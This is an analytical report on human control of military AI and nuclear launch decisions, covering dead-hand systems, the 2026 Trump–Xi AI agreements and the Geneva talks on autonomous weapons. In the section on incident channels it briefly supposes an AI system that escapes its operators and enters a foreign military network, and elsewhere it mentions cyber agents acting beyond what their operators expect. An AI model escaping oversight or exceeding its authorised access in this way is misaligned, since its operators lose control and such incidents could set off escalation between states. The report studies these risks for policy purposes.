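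"Automatically" could mean that a machine launches the missiles, or that officers have standing orders to fire once they learn that the command is under attack, which would be pre-delegation. Standing orders seem more likely, because North Korea has not described any sensors or software for a machine launch, and a country with few satellites and radars would find it difficult to build a reliable system. Standing orders would be consistent with the Lima sentence if the officers had some real choice, but a machine launch would be consistent with it only if Kim's advance plan counts as the decision.

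North Korea's law sets a lower threshold for retaliation than Perimeter does. Perimeter requires both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff, while the law requires only an attack, nuclear or not, that puts the command "in danger". South Korea has planned openly for conventional strikes on the North's leadership, so the provision is probably a warning to Seoul and Washington. North Korea published its law, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret and so lost most of the system's value as a deterrent, since an enemy can't be deterred by a threat it doesn't know about.

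Lowther and McGiffin argued for an AI-based American system in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an August 2019 article on the website War on the Rocks. They said hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders.

Despite the name, their proposal differs from the Soviet Perimeter system, which allows the leadership to wait until bombs have fallen. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that could keep up with an incoming attack, so it would apparently have to act on warning data, the kind of evidence most likely to be wrong. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike also has less need for such speed. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said publicly that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before using AI. The US government never adopted the proposal, and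 its 2022 pledge rules it out.

| | What sets off retaliation | Who acts when the leaders cannot | Does it fit the Lima sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as Hoffman and Thompson describe it | Advance permission, signs of nuclear explosions, lost communications | Duty officers in a bunker | Probably |
| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the command system | Not stated, probably officers with standing orders | Yes, if the officers have a real choice |
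| The 2019 American proposal | Detection of an attack | Software, using responses chosen in advance | Only if the advance choice counts as the decision |

### Do autocrats need a person at the button?

According to one hopeful argument, autocrats will keep launch decisions human out of self-interest. A dictator's most immediate enemies are often inside his own government, and whoever can launch nuclear weapons has enormous power over him. He should therefore keep that power to himself rather than share it with his generals or a machine. This could explain why Xi and Putin both accept the principle.

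Feaver's work on command and control shows the appeal of this argument and its limits. In a 1992 article on emerging nuclear nations, he distinguished "assertive" command, in which political leaders keep tight control of the weapons, from "delegative" command, in which officers can use them on their own. He expected the choice to depend largely on how quickly a country might have to fire and how much its leaders trust the armed forces. A leader who distrusts his officers and has plenty of time will choose assertive command, while one who trusts them and may have only minutes can delegate. Feaver's theory gives no clear answer for a leader who distrusts his officers and also fears a sudden attack, and many autocrats are in that position.

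An automatic system could appeal to such a leader because it would retaliate if a foreign enemy killed him and, unlike a general, would not try to replace him. The argument from self-interest overlooks this possibility because it assumes that personal control and human control are the same. A dictator who sets the rules for an automatic launch keeps a great deal of personal control, even if no person decides whether to launch when the time comes.

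Later research gives more weight to foreign threats than the hopeful argument does. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found in 2014 that dictators who rule personally, without a strong party or military to restrain them, are more likely than other leaders to seek nuclear weapons, and argued that such rulers see the weapons as protection for their regimes. A ruler who wants the bomb for that reason has to worry that an enemy will try to kill him before he can use it. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that countries are more likely to accept risky forms of automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. Democracies can face this fear too, but it is most likely in countries with small or vulnerable arsenals, such as North Korea.

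Several autocrats have given up sole control over launching weapons. Saddam Hussein feared coups throughout his rule, but by Iraq's own account, which UN inspectors reported in 1995, he had given commanders advance authority to fire chemical and biological weapons if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad during the Gulf War. Soviet leaders built Perimeter after decades of keeping the armed forces under party control. Kim's law gives him all decisive powers but also provides for a strike without him. These rulers still feared their rivals, but they also feared a foreign attack and made special arrangements for it.

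Democracies don't fit the argument either. Eisenhower gave American commanders authority to launch in advance, and British prime ministers write sealed instructions for submarine captains to open if the government no longer exists. Feaver's theory accounts for both cases because neither government expected a coup, so delegating carried little political risk. If he is right, autocracies should be more reluctant than democracies to delegate to people, but that is weak evidence of whether they would delegate to machines. Saltini found that the P5 bring AI into nuclear command in different ways, partly because relations between civilian and military leaders differ from country to country. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of them hide how their command systems work, so nobody can test these theories with much confidence.

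A leader who fears a decapitation strike can also try to make himself harder to kill. The 2020 meeting at which Putin called for better command systems was partly about a new command post built to withstand a nuclear attack. If such a bunker and its communications can survive an attack, the leader has less need to trust an officer or a machine with the launch decision. This option is expensive and probably more realistic for Russia or China than for North Korea.

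An autocrat has another reason to keep people involved, one that democratic leaders share. A mistaken launch would probably destroy his country and his regime. This reason weakens when a leader believes his enemies could disarm him in a surprise attack, because he must then weigh the risk of an accident against the risk of being unable to retaliate. The Ukrainian strikes on Russian bombers and radars, and the American surveillance that Chinese analysts write about, both add to the fear of such an attack.

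Perimeter shows how an autocratic government balanced these fears. The Soviet leaders kept control of the switch, so the officers in the bunker had no peacetime launch authority that they could use in a coup. The leaders left the last step to those officers, so a sensor fault alone could not start a war, and a person would still make the decision after the leaders were dead. But the leaders had to trust a few officers to fire when told to, and a more suspicious ruler might prefer to automate that step too.

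## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026: from nuclear use to major military action

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement much wider than the Lima sentence of 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. He said both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military action.

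### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump and Xi had hardly discussed AI before 2026. When they met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised it as an area for cooperation, but the two presidents did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Ten days before the Beijing summit, CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and to have experts from both governments discuss AI in nuclear operations.

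The May 14–15 summit produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first, but the two governments apply the phrase to their whole relationship, including trade.

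The presidents agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, which would be the first such talks since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Outside experts mostly advised both governments to keep the talks small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended exchanging technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, keeping export controls off the agenda, and including both senior officials and technical experts in each delegation. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) called for "AI safety in parallel", a modest alternative to a negotiated deal.

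### Washington: one dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit of September 23 to 25. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase, and the American side proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

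After the visit, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists' passages on AI. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the same items as an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

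The difference between "by" and "in" is slight, although the American wording would allow an earlier meeting. The difference in what the two governments call the technology is more visible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the ministry wrote "AI" throughout. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the White House now uses "super intelligence" for the whole field. As a result, a listener can't always tell whether an official means a future system or software that armies already use.

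China's readout of the meeting also includes a sentence that Lonergan quotes as "AI must be kept under human control". The White House's passage on the dialogue has no such sentence. Lonergan thinks it echoes the 2024 Lima agreement. It covers far more than that agreement did, since it applies to civilian as well as military AI, but it does not identify any decision that a person has to make. Lonergan notes that Beijing considers AI a matter of regime and party security as well as international security, so "human control" could also include the Communist Party's control over the technology.

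Neither list defines an incident. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts from an unofficial US–China dialogue offered two examples a week before the visit: an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, and an AI system launching a military cyber operation. Either could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The Chinese ministry also reported that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but listed it separately from the AI channel. An incident like the experts' examples would concern both the memorandum and the AI channel, and the published texts do not show which line officials should use.

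### Shenzhen: two accounts of one conversation

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout attributes this to Xi alone, whereas in 2024 both governments attributed the nuclear sentence to both presidents.

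The White House does not appear to have published its own text on the meeting, so the American account comes from interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said publicly that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it.

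Bessent went further the next day on CNBC, saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He named this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

Beijing does not seem to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account. Its silence is weak evidence of disagreement, because China's main readout of the Lima meeting also left out an agreed sentence on military AI. But the two governments' accounts of Lima both included the same nuclear sentence, while their accounts of Shenzhen share no such sentence. Xi may have made his general point about human control, Trump may have agreed, and Bessent may then have described the exchange in military terms. Or the presidents may have discussed military action in some detail, and China chose not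 to publish that part. Nine days after the meeting, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

It is also unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. IANS thought "next exchange" might refer to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the presidents met the deadline, but they discussed AI for part of an hour and without the technical experts MacCarthy and Schonander had asked for.

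| | Who is on record | What people keep | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | "Control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | China | "Control" | AI in general |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, Chinese readout | Xi | "Control" | AI in general |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, American account | Bessent | Involvement | "Any military decisions", or only major ones |

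### The missing nuclear sentence

The passages on AI that the two governments published after these meetings do not seem to repeat the 2024 sentence, although it would have been easy to agree on again and CNAS had recommended repeating it. In November, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, still argued that AI in the nuclear domain might offer more room for agreement than other questions about AI or nuclear weapons.

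The omission probably does not mean that Washington dropped the principle, since the Trump administration had promised in its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that spring to keep a human "in the loop". Trump may not have wanted to repeat a sentence that Biden negotiated. Another possible explanation is that Biden's national security adviser negotiated with China's top diplomat in 2024, while the 2026 talks took place during trade consultations between a treasury secretary and a vice premier, whose departments do not run nuclear policy.

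The presidents had a second opportunity in Shenzhen, where Vladimir Putin joined them later the same day. The three issued a joint declaration reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and made no arms control commitments. The summary of the declaration in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists UN reform, more refined fuel, resistance to international courts and the old vow about nuclear war, but not AI.

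A day earlier, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had set a standard for success: a commitment by the leaders and clear directives to begin sustained talks among diplomats, military officers and other experts. The declaration provides the commitment, but it sets no date for the dialogue, which makes it a weak directive. If the dialogue does begin, it could give Russia a forum it has lacked, where it might negotiate a joint text on human control with both the United States and China. China has so far had little reason to accept limits on its arsenal in such a forum. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts that arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the other two countries. A joint text on who decides on a launch, however, would not require China to give up any warheads.

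### What counts as "major"

Bessent gave three versions of the agreement in one interview. In the first, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI may not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions would lead to very different rules. Suppose a president orders an air campaign, and software then selects and attacks every target for a week. The campaign violates the first version unless someone takes part in each attack. Under the second, the answer depends on whether the "action" is the whole campaign or a single strike. The campaign satisfies the third because a person launched it.

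No official has explained what makes an action major. A government could judge this by the number of weapons, the expected deaths or the importance of the target, but the size of an action often becomes clear only afterward. For example, an uncrewed boat ramming a patrol ship near Taiwan would be a small action, but it could start a large war. An attack by a swarm of a thousand drones could be major even if each drone attacks only one vehicle.

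An easier test would be to count an action as major if it already needs the approval of a national leader or a top commander. Officials could apply this test immediately, but it would change almost nothing, because a human already decides on such actions by definition. Each government would also choose for itself what "major" means, as with "critical" in the Western pledge of 2022.

### What "involved" requires

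"Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control". It covers a human on the loop as well as one in the loop, and perhaps even a commander who switched the system on the day before. Bessent's first version implies that the software makes the decision and a person takes part in it, whereas in the Lima sentence humans control the decision.

Nuclear use is the clearest example of a major military action, so Bessent's formula should cover it. But the formula protects the launch decision less well than the 2024 sentence does. A leader who approves a strike chosen by software, without time to examine it, is certainly involved, but it is debatable whether he is in control. The Soviet Perimeter system would easily satisfy the formula, because officers in a bunker take the last step. The ban on autonomy in Bessent's second version is stricter and would probably rule out the American "dead hand" proposal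 of 2019, even though people would have chosen its responses in advance.

The two governments have no agreed definition. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) points out that even the experts in the unofficial dialogue had produced no joint glossary. Bessent's word "involved" is also much looser than the American experts' definition of "meaningful human control".

### Which systems the formula might touch

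Lonergan lists the military uses of AI that attract both countries, including intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations and weapons that find targets by themselves. Bessent's formula would affect these uses unevenly. Software that recommends targets would comply as long as a person approves the list, however quickly. The formula also wouldn't resolve Shanahan's worry about errors that spread through several programs before they reach a leader, because the leader would still be involved at the end.

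Under the narrower versions of the formula, an army could make wide use of weapons that attack without further approval, provided that a person ordered the operation, because most of the attacks would individually be too small to count as major. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that such weapons, when they use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, can escalate a conflict unexpectedly, fail in unfamiliar surroundings and erode human oversight.

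Defensive systems are also hard to classify. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. Shooting down one missile is hardly a major action, but firing a national missile defense would be among the most important decisions of a war. Trump announced such a defense in January 2025, the "Golden Dome for America", which Perry World House describes as a significant enhancement of American air and missile defenses. If the system had to fire faster than people can decide, Washington would have to argue either that interception is not a "major military action" or that switching the system on counts as human involvement.

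The formula may matter most for cyber operations. An AI agent can break into a network and do serious damage without anyone moving a ship or a missile, and its operators may not know in advance how far it will go. A rule against autonomous major actions would require a person to approve the attack before it does damage, and perhaps to limit what the agent can reach. But the other side could rarely tell from the damage whether a person had approved the attack.

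### Lonergan's case for confidence-building

Two weeks before Shenzhen, Lonergan argued for judging the dialogue and the incident channel agreed in September as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the two rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. She rejects judging them as arms control because they would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power, and they include no verification or enforcement. By her proposed standard, the channel could succeed even if both countries kept building military AI as fast as before.

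She looks to the Cold War for guidance but warns that today's politics and the nature of AI raise new problems. *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals* (Ashford, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s, when the crises over Berlin and Cuba frightened both superpowers. They began with small steps such as the hotline of 1963. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea gave their navies rules for encounters, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 provided for notice and observation of military exercises.

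The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is probably the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, which Lawfare also suggests as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized event that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Under an AI version, if an American agency discovered that an AI system had escaped its operators and entered a Chinese military network, officials might call Beijing, describe what the system was doing and explain how to block it. China would then have some reason to treat the intrusion as an accident before its commanders decided how to respond.

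But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call. Other Cold War measures avoided this problem because the other side could check them. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have notified each other before they launch long-range ballistic missiles, and Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the practice continues. Radar can confirm that the missile flew at the time and place given in the notice, so each test adds a little trust. The other side couldn't confirm a report that an AI system had acted by itself, at least not quickly. China has accepted missile notifications in an agreement with Russia, which suggests that it doesn't object to the practice in principle.

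CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, and that the promising ones are verifiable and build on existing rules for safety at sea and in the air. It proposed extending US–China agreements of this kind to uncrewed vehicles. This proposal is much narrower than Bessent's formula and would be easier to check, because a ship's crew can see whether a drone keeps its distance.

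### Objections from opposite directions

Some critics think even this much contact is risky. A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy claims that Beijing favors arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking but signing nothing. It notes that Japan abandoned the limits of the interwar naval treaties in 1934, after the other signatories had planned their fleets around them, and that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after signing the convention banning them.

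These are good arguments against limits that nobody can check, but they are much weaker against an incident channel such as a telephone line. A country that cheats on the channel can conceal an accident or lie about one, but it can't leave the other side with too few weapons, because the channel doesn't limit weapons. R Street's advice to talk without signing an agreement is quite close to what Lonergan describes.

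The objections do apply to the agreement Bessent announced after Lonergan wrote. A rule that AI may not be autonomous in major military actions limits a country's conduct in war, even if the rule is informal and unverified. If only one side followed it strictly, that side could be slower to act in a war, because it would have to wait for human approval while the enemy's software would not. The agreement therefore probably does affect competition, although Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

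A different objection is that China has often failed to use the channels it already has. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. China also left a defense telephone link unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. In three of these cases, Beijing considered itself the injured party and used silence to show anger. China might respond the same way to an AI incident that damaged its systems, just when the channel was most needed.

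As a partial answer, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, favor a standing dialogue modeled on the two militaries' maritime consultations, because such talks have lasted when the meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides got something practical from them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to form a habit of talking before they need it. Regular contact would at least mean that officials know whom to call and what the other side means by an incident, though it cannot make a leader pick up the phone.

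This record seems to be the most serious problem for Lonergan's approach. Her distinction answers the fear that the United States will give something away, but a confidence-building measure still has to work in a crisis. Whether the AI channel will depends partly on details neither government has published, such as who staffs it and which incidents each side must report.

### Competition alongside the talks

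Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, according to BigGo Finance. The presidents did not resolve their dispute over the chips or Chinese supplies of rare earths, the metals used in much advanced electronics. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one China could buy under license. He said China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind.

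In the same interview, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defense against them was the lead held by American laboratories. An incident channel would have to handle such attacks. If the US government already attributes them to Chinese models, it may first use the channel to make accusations rather than to report accidents.

Earlier in the year, both governments had also declined to join a wider declaration at the third summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, although China sent a delegation and promoted its idea of "human-centered" military AI (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). In their later contacts, each government could choose its own words and publish only what it liked. The presidents may meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which Ng (2026), in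 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected both to attend.

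## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

On the night of November 20, 2026, the same day Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once someone activates these weapons, they select and attack targets without further human action. Several armies want them, while no government is known to want a machine that orders nuclear launches.

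The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty from the early 1980s that limits weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The convention last banned a new type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995.

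### Thirteen years of talks

The parties decided to take up autonomous weapons in 2013, and a group of government experts has led the work since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the group had agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Support was also growing for a two-tier treaty or set of guidelines, which would prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict all the others. The states had not agreed on which weapons belong in which tier.

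The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a "rolling text" that he updated as delegations worked through it. Forty-two states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, but they also did not specify whether the instrument should be binding.

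The General Assembly also held two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Some states liked the Assembly because it includes every UN member and does not need consensus. States could also use it to discuss matters the Geneva talks mostly leave aside, such as police use of the weapons and their spread to armed groups. Most states still preferred to negotiate in the CCW. The expert group agreed on a text in early September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and the convention's review conference that November had to decide what to do next.

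### "Context-appropriate human control and judgment"

In den Bosch proposed this phrase to settle an old argument. Some states hold that the laws of war require "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, a term that Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others say the required human role depends on the circumstances. For example, a crew defending a ship on the open sea might only need to switch on a gun that shoots down missiles, while a drone that targets vehicles in a town would need much closer supervision.

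Most states endorsed the phrase in 2025 but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that existing law already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States replied that human control and judgment are useful guidance for obeying the law but not legal requirements. If Austria is right, an army that uses a weapon without such control is already breaking the law, and a treaty would only make the existing duty explicit. On the American view, a country that did not join the treaty would have no such duty.

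India and Israel instead questioned whether the phrase would leave states unsure if they needed human control during design and deployment as well as during use. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia rejects both the phrase and "meaningful human control".

The American preference for "judgment" predates these talks. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise that judgment when they decide where and when to release a weapon, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. "Context-appropriate" similarly leaves each government room to interpret its obligations, much as "critical" does in the Western nuclear pledge and "major" does in Bessent's formula. The phrase probably won so much support because it does not settle how much control is required.

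### Which weapons would a treaty cover?

The states also haven't agreed on a definition of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word "lethal", which is in the expert group's mandate. Most others want to drop it, because death results from how someone uses a weapon, and because the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. The Red Cross suggested adding that a weapon can be covered even if some uses of it kill nobody. Israel and the United States initially supported this.

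States also disagree about whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should mention identifying targets as well as selecting and attacking them. India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that do all three autonomously, because they fear that a definition without "identify" would include ordinary guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word could make the definition too narrow. Bruun and colleagues think the underlying disagreement is over which weapons each state wants to keep out of any future rules.

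China would ban only an especially narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, it listed five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control for their entire mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the circumstances or target, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently must have all five features to count as unacceptable, so one that could be switched off would be exempt.

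Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed indiscriminately, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. China can therefore favor a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. That requirement may be less strict than it sounds, because the 2022 paper allows a weapon to have a high degree of autonomy and still count as controlled.

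### The positions before the conference

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft treaty that year. A coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, backed a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. The three governments behind the 2022 nuclear pledge were divided on autonomous weapons. France supported a negotiating mandate, the United States opposed one, and Britain did not endorse the coalition's statement.

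Estimates of the wider support vary. Before the conference, the Red Cross counted more than 70 states in favor of negotiations. Halfway through it, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The United States mostly wanted each country to set its own controls in line with existing law. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia also opposed binding rules, as it had at a UN meeting on military AI in June.

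In 2024 the United States supported an Austrian-sponsored General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but it voted against the 2025 version, which called for finishing the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations". The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi also opposed it, and China abstained. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a new resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

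The United States made the same switch on a broader resolution on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. It voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025, when the Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other opponents were Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Britain and France were among the co-sponsors, and China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

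Although the 2025 text only arranged three days of informal discussion, the American delegation told the First Committee that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It called the United States the "gold standard" for military use of the technology and said it welcomed discussions outside the UN. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States stayed away from the meeting, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. The participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, and agreed on none of them.

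The third summit on responsible military AI, held outside the UN, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. According to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its non-binding declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The United States had adopted the Seoul blueprint in 2024, so its refusal in Spain suggests that the Trump administration dislikes shared rules on military AI even when the UN has no part in them. However, the administration was willing to discuss human involvement with Xi nine months later.

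### The decision of November 21

The most detailed account of the review conference is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Løvold writes that Russia began the week by blocking the agenda. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported this early in the week, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in brackets, which mark disagreement.

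On Friday afternoon, delegates considered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions, and by 2 a.m. the text no longer specified that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

| Text | Task | Intended result |
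|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate during 2027 | A draft protocol |
| Schialer, October | Negotiate during 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol |
| About 2:00 a.m., November 21 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Adopted, November 21 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument", legal force undecided |

The conference adopted a new mandate that gives experts two years, until 2028, to write the rules. They could produce a binding protocol, voluntary guidelines or nothing, since Russia, the United States or any other party can block the result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the talks collapsed, which is accurate only for the attempt to start treaty negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant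 achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Her view has some basis, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself rather than only its elements, but this is a small gain after 13 years.

Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, although in his account Russia made the final objections. He does not mention China as an obstacle. China may not have needed to object while the other two did, and its own definition would have protected most of its weapons anyway.

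Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate elsewhere. Governments frustrated by the need for consensus went outside the UN to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties are strong, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might pressure those three countries, but it would not bind them.

### Why this is harder than the nuclear pledge

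Autonomous weapons are useful in ordinary fighting. A drone that finds its own target can keep going when jamming cuts the link to its operator, and one soldier can send out many. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, partly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Yuan reports that the Chinese military is working on AI for tracking moving targets. Unlike the Lima sentence, a strict rule on human control would make both countries give up capabilities they are paying for.

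The number of users also matters. A promise by two of the nine nuclear-armed countries covers a large part of the nuclear danger, but dozens of countries and some armed groups can build or buy armed drones. If the United States and China restricted their autonomous weapons, each would still have to plan for opponents that had not.

Nuclear launch decisions also differ from battlefield targeting decisions in speed. A president may have only a few minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, but would probably decide only once. A ship attacked by a swarm of drones might have to choose dozens of targets within seconds, which is a good argument for automatic defenses. That argument is much weaker for a drone that circles for an hour looking for a tank, because there is often time to ask someone, provided the radio link works.

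A nuclear launch is also easier to define than an autonomous weapon. It begins with an order from an identifiable person, and nobody confuses it with routine use of a guided missile. Both governments in Lima knew which decision they meant, but the states in Geneva cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, let alone on how much control each type needs.

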